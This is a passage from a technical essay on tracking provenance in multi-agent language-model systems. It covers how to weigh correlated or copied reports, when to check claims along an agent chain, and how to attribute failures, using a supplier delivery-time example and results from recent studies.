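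Withdrawing a claim also doesn't reverse what an agent has already done. If the planning agent has booked the assembly line for 30 April, somebody has to cancel the booking. The system can at least flag such bookings if it records each action along with the claims behind it.

### MAP-Graph

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem with a shared memory for language-model agents, in which each record lists the sources and earlier records it came from. When somebody revokes a source, the system keeps the records derived from it but treats them as affected. Before an agent acts, the system traces the ancestry of the records that support the action. It blocks a high-risk action if any supporting record is affected. For less risky actions, it may instead ask for verification or remove the affected content.

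MAP-Graph is stricter than Doyle's method in one respect, because it checks whether anything in a claim's ancestry is bad, whereas Doyle's system checks whether the claim still has a complete justification. If a single record said that the parts would arrive before 1 June and listed both the delivery time and the guarantee as parents, revoking the delivery time would mark the record as affected even though the guarantee still supported it. MAP-Graph also doesn't detect that a 60-day notice has replaced a 40-day one. Somebody has to revoke the old source, and Wang and colleagues say that the system doesn't perform automatic truth maintenance.

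They tested it on 2,700 synthetic tasks with a small model, Qwen2.5 7B. In 450 of the tasks, permission to use a source was withdrawn before the agent proposed an action. These are the shares of those tasks in which each system still allowed the action:

| System | Actions allowed after withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Shared memory without provenance | 47.6% |
| No memory beyond the current conversation | 39.8% |
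| Source and permission details, but no tracing of ancestry | 39.3% |
| Ancestry check before high-risk actions only | 23.8% |
| MAP-Graph | 0% |
| MAP-Graph without the rules for affected records | 39.8% |
| MAP-Graph without the check before actions | 35.1% |

The last two rows suggest that a system needs both to mark the affected records and to check them before acting. MAP-Graph allowed 90.2% of the actions in tasks with nothing wrong, slightly more than any of the alternatives, so it didn't get its result by blocking everything. But the agents with no stored memory allowed 39.8% of the actions after a withdrawal, so these rates partly reflect how readily the model approves an action, not only how revoked information spreads through memory. The 450 tasks are also variations on 45 scenarios, and even with no failures in those, the true failure rate on new scenarios could be as high as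 about 6%.

The test measured whether the system obeyed withdrawn permissions, not whether it corrected facts. No task required it to replace an old value with a new one and rework the conclusions, and none checked whether it kept a conclusion that had other support. When the agent wrote a record, the system listed as its origins everything the agent had retrieved or could see at the time. In longer work, this would mark many records as derived from the revoked source when they never used it.

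## Weighing several reports that may share one source

Once a claim has spread, an agent may receive it from several others, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Suppose the planning agent hears that the supplier is about to stop making a part. Before hearing any reports, it puts the probability at 20%. Each source has an 80% chance of reporting the claim if it's true and a 20% chance of reporting it by mistake if it's false, so a report is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it's false.

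### The arithmetic of double counting

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 1/4, and each independent report multiplies the odds by 4.

| Reports received | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 20% |
| One | 1/4 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| Three independent reports | 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |
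| Three copies of one report | 1/4 × 4 = 1 | 50% |

An agent that mistakes the copies for independent reports is 94% sure of something that has an even chance of being false.

Many reports fall between these extremes, for example when three agents read the same document and each sometimes misreads it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, model this with a source that may be wrong and reports that sometimes misstate the source. Their method gives these results for the example:

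| Correlation between the reports' errors | Three agreeing reports are worth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 independent reports | 94% |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 58% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 50% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes about 70% of what the second and third reports would have added.

For numerical estimates there is a simple formula. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that it is exact when errors follow a normal distribution and every pair of reports has the same correlation ρ:

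m reports are worth m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones

With ρ = 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of reports is ever worth more than two.

Bara also proves that the text of the reports can't in general show whether they are independent or copied. If the planning agent has two matching reports, the right probability is 50% if one is a copy and 80% if they are independent. The wording can be identical in both cases, so a rule based only on the text must give the same answer in both and will be off by at least 15 percentage points in one of them.

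### An estimate that returns to its sender

Engineers ran into this problem in networks of sensors that exchange estimates. Suppose sensor A has an estimate with a variance (average squared error) of 1. It sends the estimate to sensor B, which has no measurement of its own and sends the same estimate back. If A treats the returned estimate as a new measurement, it calculates a variance of 1/2, although its actual error hasn't changed. After ten such exchanges, the calculated variance is below 0.001.

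Agents can do the same through shared memory. The search agent stores the 40-day delivery time, the summarising agent rewrites the entry, and the search agent later finds the new version and takes it as confirmation.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes less obvious causes, such as two sensors that rely on the same map. It recommends that, where possible, sensors exchange only what a new measurement adds to their predictions rather than their complete estimates. The equivalent for agents is to pass on observations instead of overall conclusions. "The freight company's log shows 58 days" is safer to combine with other reports than "I am now 80% sure that delivery takes 60 days", which may already be partly based on the recipient's earlier report.

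When nobody knows how strongly two estimates depend on each other, engineers can use covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. For estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, it chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculates

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P × (w × x₁/P₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/P₂)

The weights add up to 1, so a repeated estimate can't make the result look more precise. Take two forecasts of a delivery time, 40 days and 44 days, each with a variance of 4:

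| Method | Combined forecast | Variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume independence | 42 days | 2 | 1.4 days |
| Covariance intersection, w = 1/2 | 42 days | 4 | 2 days |

The true variance of this average is 2 + 2ρ, which is at most 4. Covariance intersection therefore never overstates the precision if the two original variances are right. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* calls such an estimate conservative.

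The drawback is that the method ignores any independent information. If the forecasts are independent, the true variance is 2, but the method reports 4. A hundred more forecasts with the same variance wouldn't lower that figure. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the results pessimistic for this reason, and *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) treats the lost precision as a reason to measure the correlation. If one forecast is more precise than the other, the method gets the lowest variance by keeping the more precise one and ignoring the other. It can gain more in two dimensions, where one sensor may be accurate from north to south and another from east to west.

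A similar rule for yes-or-no claims gives the reports weights that add up to 1. If three reports each have a weight of one-third, each multiplies the odds by 4^(1/3). Together they multiply the odds by 4, which brings the probability to 50%, the same result as for three copies of one report.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency.

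Pickering (1999), the American envoy who explained the attack to China, traced it in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* to an intelligence officer who had the agency's street address but no map that showed its building. The officer estimated the position from house numbers on parallel streets, which gives only an approximate location, and picked out the embassy, about 300 metres from the agency.

Two kinds of check failed to catch the mistake. Reviewers at the US European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those analysts had entered in a database. Pickering called this process circular, and it resembles the sensor that receives its own estimate back. The military also checked for buildings it must not hit, but its databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Consulting more databases would not have helped because, according to Pickering, nobody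 had built them independently and they contained the same outdated information.

The officer's method, not the databases, caused the misidentification, although accurate databases would have exposed the error. CIA director Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, also thought the public had paid too much attention to an outdated map.

Missing provenance contributed too. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Deputy Defense Secretary Hamre (1999) testified that the target folder didn't include the method used to locate the target. Senior officers would have questioned the location if they had known the method. According to Tenet, the folder also had no cautionary language, so reviewers assumed the location was accurate.

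Independent evidence was available. The phone book listed the embassy's new address, and some American officials had visited the building, but nobody involved in the review consulted them. Another intelligence officer remembered information placing the agency a block from the target. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the attack, but his doubts never reached anyone senior enough to stop it.

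These are American official accounts. China rejected Pickering's explanation as "unconvincing", according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*.

### A medical claim with 220,553 citation paths

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a claim about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations between them. Following the citations from paper to paper, he counted 220,553 paths that supported the claim.

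The number of citation paths grows much faster than the amount of evidence. If a paper cites two reviews and both reviews cite the same three experiments, the paper has six paths to three experiments. In Greenberg's network, 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by one research group.

Only four of the ten most authoritative papers contained data on the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim, but they received only 6% of the citations to papers with data. Two of those six also came from the laboratory behind the four supportive papers, so authors seem to have avoided citing the unwelcome results rather than the laboratory.

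Greenberg also simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then became authoritative too.

He studied why people believed the claim, not whether it was true, so his results don't show that it was false. But they do show a limit of tracing reports to their sources. An agent that followed the citations would have discovered how many led to one laboratory, but it would probably have missed the critical papers, because few citations led to them. It would have had to search separately for contrary evidence.

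### How language models treat copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether language models count copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not know the answers, and presented them in reports from invented news outlets. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows how many they accepted with reports:

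| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies and a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

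A model that accounted for copying would treat three copies like one report. Llama and phi4 clearly didn't, but the increases for the Gemini models could be due to chance. Llama responded mainly to the number of outlets, which is worrying for a system in which three named agents relay the same notice.

The note about the shared source had no clear effect on Llama or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim with the note, although it had accepted 64% after a single report. It also rejected every true claim about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as a reason to count three reports as one.

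Newer models can do the arithmetic when the prompt gives them the information they need. Shao and colleagues showed four models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how accurate the reports were and how much they depended on one another. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities.

Telling these two models to count each source once made their estimates less accurate. Both followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their estimates were typically off by about 21 percentage points because they ignored reports that contained real evidence. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate in this situation, but it helped when the reports were exact copies. A designer therefore needs to know how the reports arose to judge whether the instruction will help.

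### Removing copies before the model sees them

Metales and colleagues also tried showing the model only one report from each group of copies. They inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and used software to find copies and rewrites. With every report shown, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With one report per group, it accepted 9% of those spread by copying, 14% of those spread by rewriting, and 34% of those spread by rewrites that included invented details. The method also lowered the acceptance rate for true claims by 2.4 to 10 percentage points across phi4 and Llama.

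A rule that only required two sources worked much worse. In a simulation, it accepted 57% of false claims that had one origin and ten copies. The software recognised 92% of copies, so the chance of missing at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%, and the rule counted any missed copy as a second source. The rule also rejected half of the true claims because they had only one source.

Reworded copies are harder to find. Software that compared wording recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the rewrites by language models. Comparing names, numbers and other details caught 91% of the rewrites by one of those models, phi4. It caught only 17% of the article pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

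Bara tested similar software on reports whose explanations came from fixed templates. Changing the template changed the software's estimate of the number of sources by 1.4, while changing the true number from one to four changed it by only 0.04. The test was deliberately artificial, but it shows how badly wording can distort such estimates.

### Errors that models share

Rereading a document with the same model adds little information. Bara had a small Claude model read memos about invented companies and work out their revenue. If its reading errors had been independent, averaging 32 readings of one memo would have reduced the typical error by about 40%. The actual reduction was about 10%, because the model tended to make the same mistake each time. The 32 readings were worth about 1.2 independent reports, by the formula for correlated estimates.

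Treating the readings as independent also produced false confidence. Ranges meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time did so 94% of the time with one reading, but only 26% of the time with 32. When 16 readings came from 16 separate memos, the figure was 93%, even though the same model had read them all. In this test, sharing a model caused problems mainly when the agents also shared a document.

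Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

Voting can't correct an error that most voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, though some of this agreement is due to chance because multiple-choice questions have few options.

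A reviewer may not catch an error that several reports took from one source. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that drew conclusions from one shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason. Models more often adopt an outside error when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible, so a reviewer based on the same model as the agents may be especially likely to accept their mistake.

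### Counting roots instead of reports

The root of a report is the original document or measurement behind it. Suppose that on 25 March the planning agent has five reports that the supplier's delivery time is now 60 days:

| Report | Root |
|---|---|
| The search agent's summary | The supplier's notice of 12 March |
| The summarising agent's message | The supplier's notice of 12 March |
| An article in a trade newsletter | The supplier's notice of 12 March |
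| A freight company's log | The company's own record of arrivals |
| An entry in shared memory | Unknown |

The planning agent, or preferably the software around it, can weigh them as follows:

1. Trace each report to its root through the derivation links in its record. The links may end at the newsletter article, so look there for a credit line or a quotation that leads to the notice.
2. Group the reports by root.
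3. Count each root once. If the claim starts at 20% and each root multiplies the odds by 4, the two known roots give 80%. Counting all five reports would give 99.6%.
4. Ask whether the roots share a method or a model. The freight company's log might contain dates copied from the supplier's promises instead of actual arrivals, or one model might have misread both documents in the same way.

Step 3 is a cautious default. If the log covers several shipments, each one adds some evidence, and past data may show how strongly their delays are correlated. The agent should also search for roots that contradict the claim, because they lower the odds that it is true. Step 4 can't rule out every hidden connection. Metales and colleagues found no solution for cases where outlets agree on a false story without copying each other.

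The entry with no known root could be another copy of the notice, which would leave the probability at 80%, or an independent observation, which would raise it to 94%. The agent should calculate both probabilities and check whether they lead to different decisions. If no report has a known root, the agent should count them all as one report at most.

When the decision does change, a new report from a known root is more useful than another report of unknown origin. The planning agent can ask the supplier, much as the agents in Kwon's test consulted an official directory. If there is no time to ask, the safer figure depends on which mistake would do more harm. The company should use 80% when deciding whether to commit money based on the claim. For a warning of a fire at the supplier's factory, it should prepare for the higher figure, because ignoring a real second report could be worse than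 a false alarm.

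## Checking claims against their sources and tracing errors back

Even after several reports are traced to one document, a person or program still has to check that they match it. A designer has to decide where in the chain to do this check.

### Early checks and late checks

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this on a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer looks for inconsistencies. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text.

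After the researcher answered 140 questions, a program altered 346 figures in the answers, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar then looked for these errors in each agent's output, using GPT-4o to judge the text without seeing the filings and ordinary software to compare the numbers with reference figures.

| Output checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by software | Found by either |
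|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Rewriting makes a figure harder to check. Anyone can look up "costs were $71.2 billion" in a filing, but checking "costs rose 8.3%" means redoing the calculation. Some of the decline probably comes from agents leaving figures out, which is more harmless. In a later run without any checks, only 65.9% of the altered figures were still in the writer's text. Singh and Pawar count the 23.7% of errors that neither method found at the end as surviving undetected, but some may have dropped out of the text.

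A stronger judge helps only up to a point. When checking the researcher's output, where errors are easiest to spot, four other models found between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of them. Errors in dollar amounts were harder to spot than errors in percentages, because a cost figure that is 13% too high can look ordinary for a large company. A delivery time of 40 days instead of 60 also looks ordinary, so a judge needs the supplier's notice to find the error.

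The main experiment compared three versions of the chain, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the third version, software checked the numbers at every handoff and told the next agent what to correct.

| | No check | Check after the last agent | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without any of the errors, of 140 | 26 | 28 | 96 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

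The check after the last agent could find errors but not correct them, because no agent came after it. The first two versions therefore produced their reports in the same way, and the 2.3-point difference between them is probably chance. The third version's 42-point advantage shows that correcting errors works better than only finding them. It doesn't show how much better early correction is than late correction. Measuring that would require a final check that can send the report back.

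The software also had reference figures, which a live system usually lacks. The closest substitute is the passage saved in each claim record. With the reference figures, only 1 of 266 interventions was a false alarm. But in 87 of them, the next agent removed the wrong figure without inserting the right one, which lowered the quality score. A check should therefore supply the correct value and the passage that supports it.

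### Why three checks caught little more than one

If checks miss errors independently, the share of errors that gets past all of them is the product of the shares that get past each one. The three checks between the agents missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, so the predicted survival is

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%

The measured figure was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to the software failing to match numbers that agents had rounded or reformatted.

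The results also contradict the assumption that the checks fail independently. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later two caught only about 5 of the 85 errors that the first had missed. The same program probably failed on the same number formats each time. That left 23.1% of the errors undetected, more than twice the predicted share. Fewer reached the final report, presumably because agents dropped some of the figures on their own.

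The third check's low catch rate is also misleading, because the rates appear to be shares of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text by then. The results still support Singh and Pawar's recommendation to check before the first rewrite, but a second check is more useful if it works differently from the first.

They also recommend checking information before it goes into memory, since every later agent may read it. This works for errors that exist from the start, as all 346 did, but not for facts that change later. If the supplier changed its delivery time to 60 days on 12 March, a check on 5 March would have correctly found that "Delivery takes 40 days" matched the notice. Agents should therefore check the wording before the first rewrite, and check that the delivery time is still current immediately before placing the order.

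### When later agents reduce errors

Later agents don't always make answers worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on general topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning its claims matched reference facts less well. In the three-agent chains, the average score improved from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, while factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769.

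The study also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% wrong and made 7.3% worse. They deleted another 11.4%, which improves the error score but can remove useful content. In 3.8% of cases, they damaged or removed a correct claim.

Some of the improvement may come from Llama 3 70B and not from the repeated revision. In the main runs, the averages for GPT-5.3 and Llama exactly match the averages for the first and third positions, so GPT-5.3 apparently always wrote first and Llama always wrote third. A separate test with other orders suggests that revision helped too. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when it wrote first. Accuracy in those chains was 0.789 and 0.791, so the loss of accuracy may also be specific to Llama.

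The two studies may have reached conflicting results because their agents could see different things. Jamshidi and colleagues gave each agent the original question and all earlier answers, so a later agent could notice that a claim had changed or didn't answer the question. Singh and Pawar's agents saw only the latest text. The topics also differed. A model knows a lot about photosynthesis from its training but can't be expected to know one company's costs. Neither study varied only what the agents could see, so that first explanation remains untested. Neither study tried structured handoffs like those that kept claims intact in Cao and Dou's chains.

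If the supplier's delivery time is wrong, a planning agent can't correct it from general knowledge, as it might correct a false claim about photosynthesis. The delivery time is a particular fact, like a company's costs, so showing the agent all the earlier messages would help only if one of them quoted the notice.

### A citation that exists and one that supports the claim

A program can confirm that a cited passage exists, but a reader has to decide whether it supports the sentence. Each of these sentences could cite the record of the supplier's notice, c-0412:

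| Sentence | Does the citation exist? | Does it support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| On 10 January, the supplier gave a delivery time of 40 calendar days for standard orders | Yes | Yes |
| Custom parts take 40 days | Yes | No, the notice covers standard orders only |
| The supplier delivers within 40 days | Yes | No, the notice states terms, not actual deliveries |
| Delivery takes 40 days as of 20 March | Yes | No, the notice can't show that its terms still apply |

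A checker that saw only the sentence with the number might accept all four. It also needs the conditions and the source date.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from material that merely influenced it. For example, a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. If a log shows that text from a document reached an answer but nobody has compared the two, the survey calls the link a "candidate". Software that records links automatically should label them as candidates until a person or a model has compared the text and the answer.

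### Following a wrong output back

Suppose the parts haven't arrived on 29 April, and the company wants to know why. An investigator can use claim records to trace the wrong date back through its derivation links, comparing what each agent received with what it passed on.

| What the agent received | What it passed on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | The error entered at this step |
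| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | The error entered earlier |
| Correct at the time, but since changed | The old value | The claim went stale, so look for the last chance to check it |

The planning agent's arithmetic was correct. The summarising agent had kept the number but dropped its source and date. The search agent's record matched the notice. The supplier's next notice, dated 12 March, explains the delay, and the planning agent had the last chance to find it before ordering. The links used to trace this error also show which other conclusions the company has to withdraw.

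In a long chain, an investigator can start by checking the claim at the middle. If it is still correct there, the error entered later; if not, it entered earlier. Repeating this on the remaining half finds one error among 16 handoffs in four comparisons, provided no agent corrected the claim before another damaged it again.

Yu and colleagues showed, by testing logs, that the investigator also needs to know what each agent received. The TraceElephant benchmark includes this information for every step, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

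### Finding the responsible agent from a log

Most systems keep only a log of messages and actions, so researchers have tested whether language models can find an error from that log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts identified the decisive error, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

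Identifying the responsible agent is hard even for people. The three experts needed 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. It is hard because it requires guessing what another agent would have done. In the supplier example, asking the supplier on 20 March would have revealed the 60 days, so correcting the planning agent would have prevented the failure. Restoring the date on 5 March would have prevented it only if the planning agent had then acted on the date.

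Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model read the log. Their best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Later methods do better. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), AgenTracer's developers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 2,500 failures with labelled steps. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) present EMFA in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. It reconstructs how an error spread, then assesses whether repairing a suspected step would have prevented the failure. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) first estimate which earlier messages each decision relied on, then check whether the agent used them faithfully. Their judge is Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers.

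These are the percentages of correct answers on the benchmark's two parts, when the judge didn't know the right answer to the original task:

| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| AgenTracer | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
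| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Jev reads the whole log | 50.0 | 24.1 | 64.3 | 50.0 |
| BLADE with Jev | 58.6 | 31.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |

The best methods miss the exact step where the error occurred about half the time on the generated teams and two-thirds of the time on Magentic-One, a hand-built system with longer logs. The choice of judge matters as much as the method, since Jev, given the plain log, matched EMFA's step accuracy on the generated teams.

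Guo and colleagues also show that knowing where information came from isn't enough. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Adding the estimated links between messages to the log improved step accuracy on some sets of failures and slightly lowered it on another. Adding the checks of how agents had used each message raised it by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets. This gain is small, amounting to two more correct answers out of 58 on Magentic-One.

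Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, a model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute the failure to a different agent in 21 of them.

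The same study examined 95 failed runs in detail. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents rarely acted on it. A rule against storing claims without a source ranked as the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other remedy. However, a Claude model made these judgements, and nobody reran the tasks with the remedies in place.

More recent models also struggle with long logs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in long runs by single agents. The best result was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use. A 4-billion-parameter model they trained for this task did better.

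For now, such methods are more useful for finding patterns than for assigning blame in a single case. Zhang and colleagues' three methods all identified the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures, but they were often wrong about individual runs. None of these studies gave claim records to the judge, so nobody knows how much the records would improve its accuracy.

### A test with planted claims

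A designer can measure a system directly by planting claims whose history is known. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, does something similar with errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers insert an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run now fails, so they know the cause. A test of relayed facts can be built in six steps:

1. Write pages about invented companies, so that no model can know the facts from training. Record each claim's source, source date, conditions and status. Include some rumours and some old notices.
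2. Give the agents tasks that depend on these claims, and control the clock so that a test of several weeks takes minutes.
3. After the second handoff, change a random half of the sources. Keep the new values plausible, for example 60 days instead of 40, and leave the other half alone for comparison.
4. Save what every agent receives and passes on.
5. Run the same tasks with plain text, with a structured format that contains only the claim, and with full records. The second version is the comparison missing from Cao and Dou's experiment.
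6. To compare early and late checks, give both the same references and the same power to correct.

The results should be scored at every handoff as well as at the end:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What to count separately |
|---|---|---|
| Source retention | Share of arriving claims whose citation leads to the planted source | Claims that never arrive |
| Citation support | Share of citations whose passage supports the sentence | Citations that don't exist |
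| Date retention | Share of arriving claims with the planted source date | Missing dates and wrong dates |
| Correct status | Share of arriving claims with the planted status | Rumours presented as facts |
| Use of stale claims | Share of decisions affected by a change that still use the old value | Unnecessary lookups when nothing has changed |
| Time to correction | Median time from the change until the agent uses the new value | Claims that nobody corrects |

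The last column prevents misleading scores. A system can achieve perfect source retention by dropping every claim that is hard to cite. Average time to correction can improve as the system gets worse if it leaves out claims that were never corrected. The median should count those claims as taking longer to correct than the test lasted.

Software can score everything except citation support and some changes of status. For these, a person should check a sample of the judge's decisions. The test also needs about 200 independent runs per version to detect a fall in stale use from 20% to 10%.

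Planted errors may be easier to trace than natural ones. BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of the planted Magentic-One failures, compared with 31.0% of the natural ones. Length may explain part of the difference, since accuracy fell to 56.1% on planted failures with more than seven agent steps. Good results on planted claims should therefore count as a best case.

### The test on the supplier's delivery time

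For the supplier example, the tester plants the notice of 10 January, changes the delivery time to 60 days on 12 March, and has the planning agent order on 20 March. If the agent doesn't ask the supplier, it learns of the change on 25 March. The expected scores for three versions of the system are:

| Measure | Plain text | Full record, no check before ordering | Full record and a check before ordering |
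|---|---|---|---|
| Source retained | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source date retained | No, only 5 March remains | Yes | Yes |
| Correct status | No, a report has become a fact | Yes | Yes |
| Stale claim used | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time to correction | 13 days | 13 days | 8 days |

The middle version gets full marks for retention, but the order is still based on the old delivery time. Its record makes the mistake easy to trace but doesn't prevent it. In the last version, the planning agent asks the supplier on 20 March, learns that delivery now takes 60 days, and plans for delivery on 19 May.

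The tester should then repeat the run without changing the notice. The right result is an order based on 40 days. An agent that asks the supplier before every order would avoid stale claims in both runs, but in the second run its question would count as an unnecessary lookup if the fact rarely changes or a mistake would do little harm.
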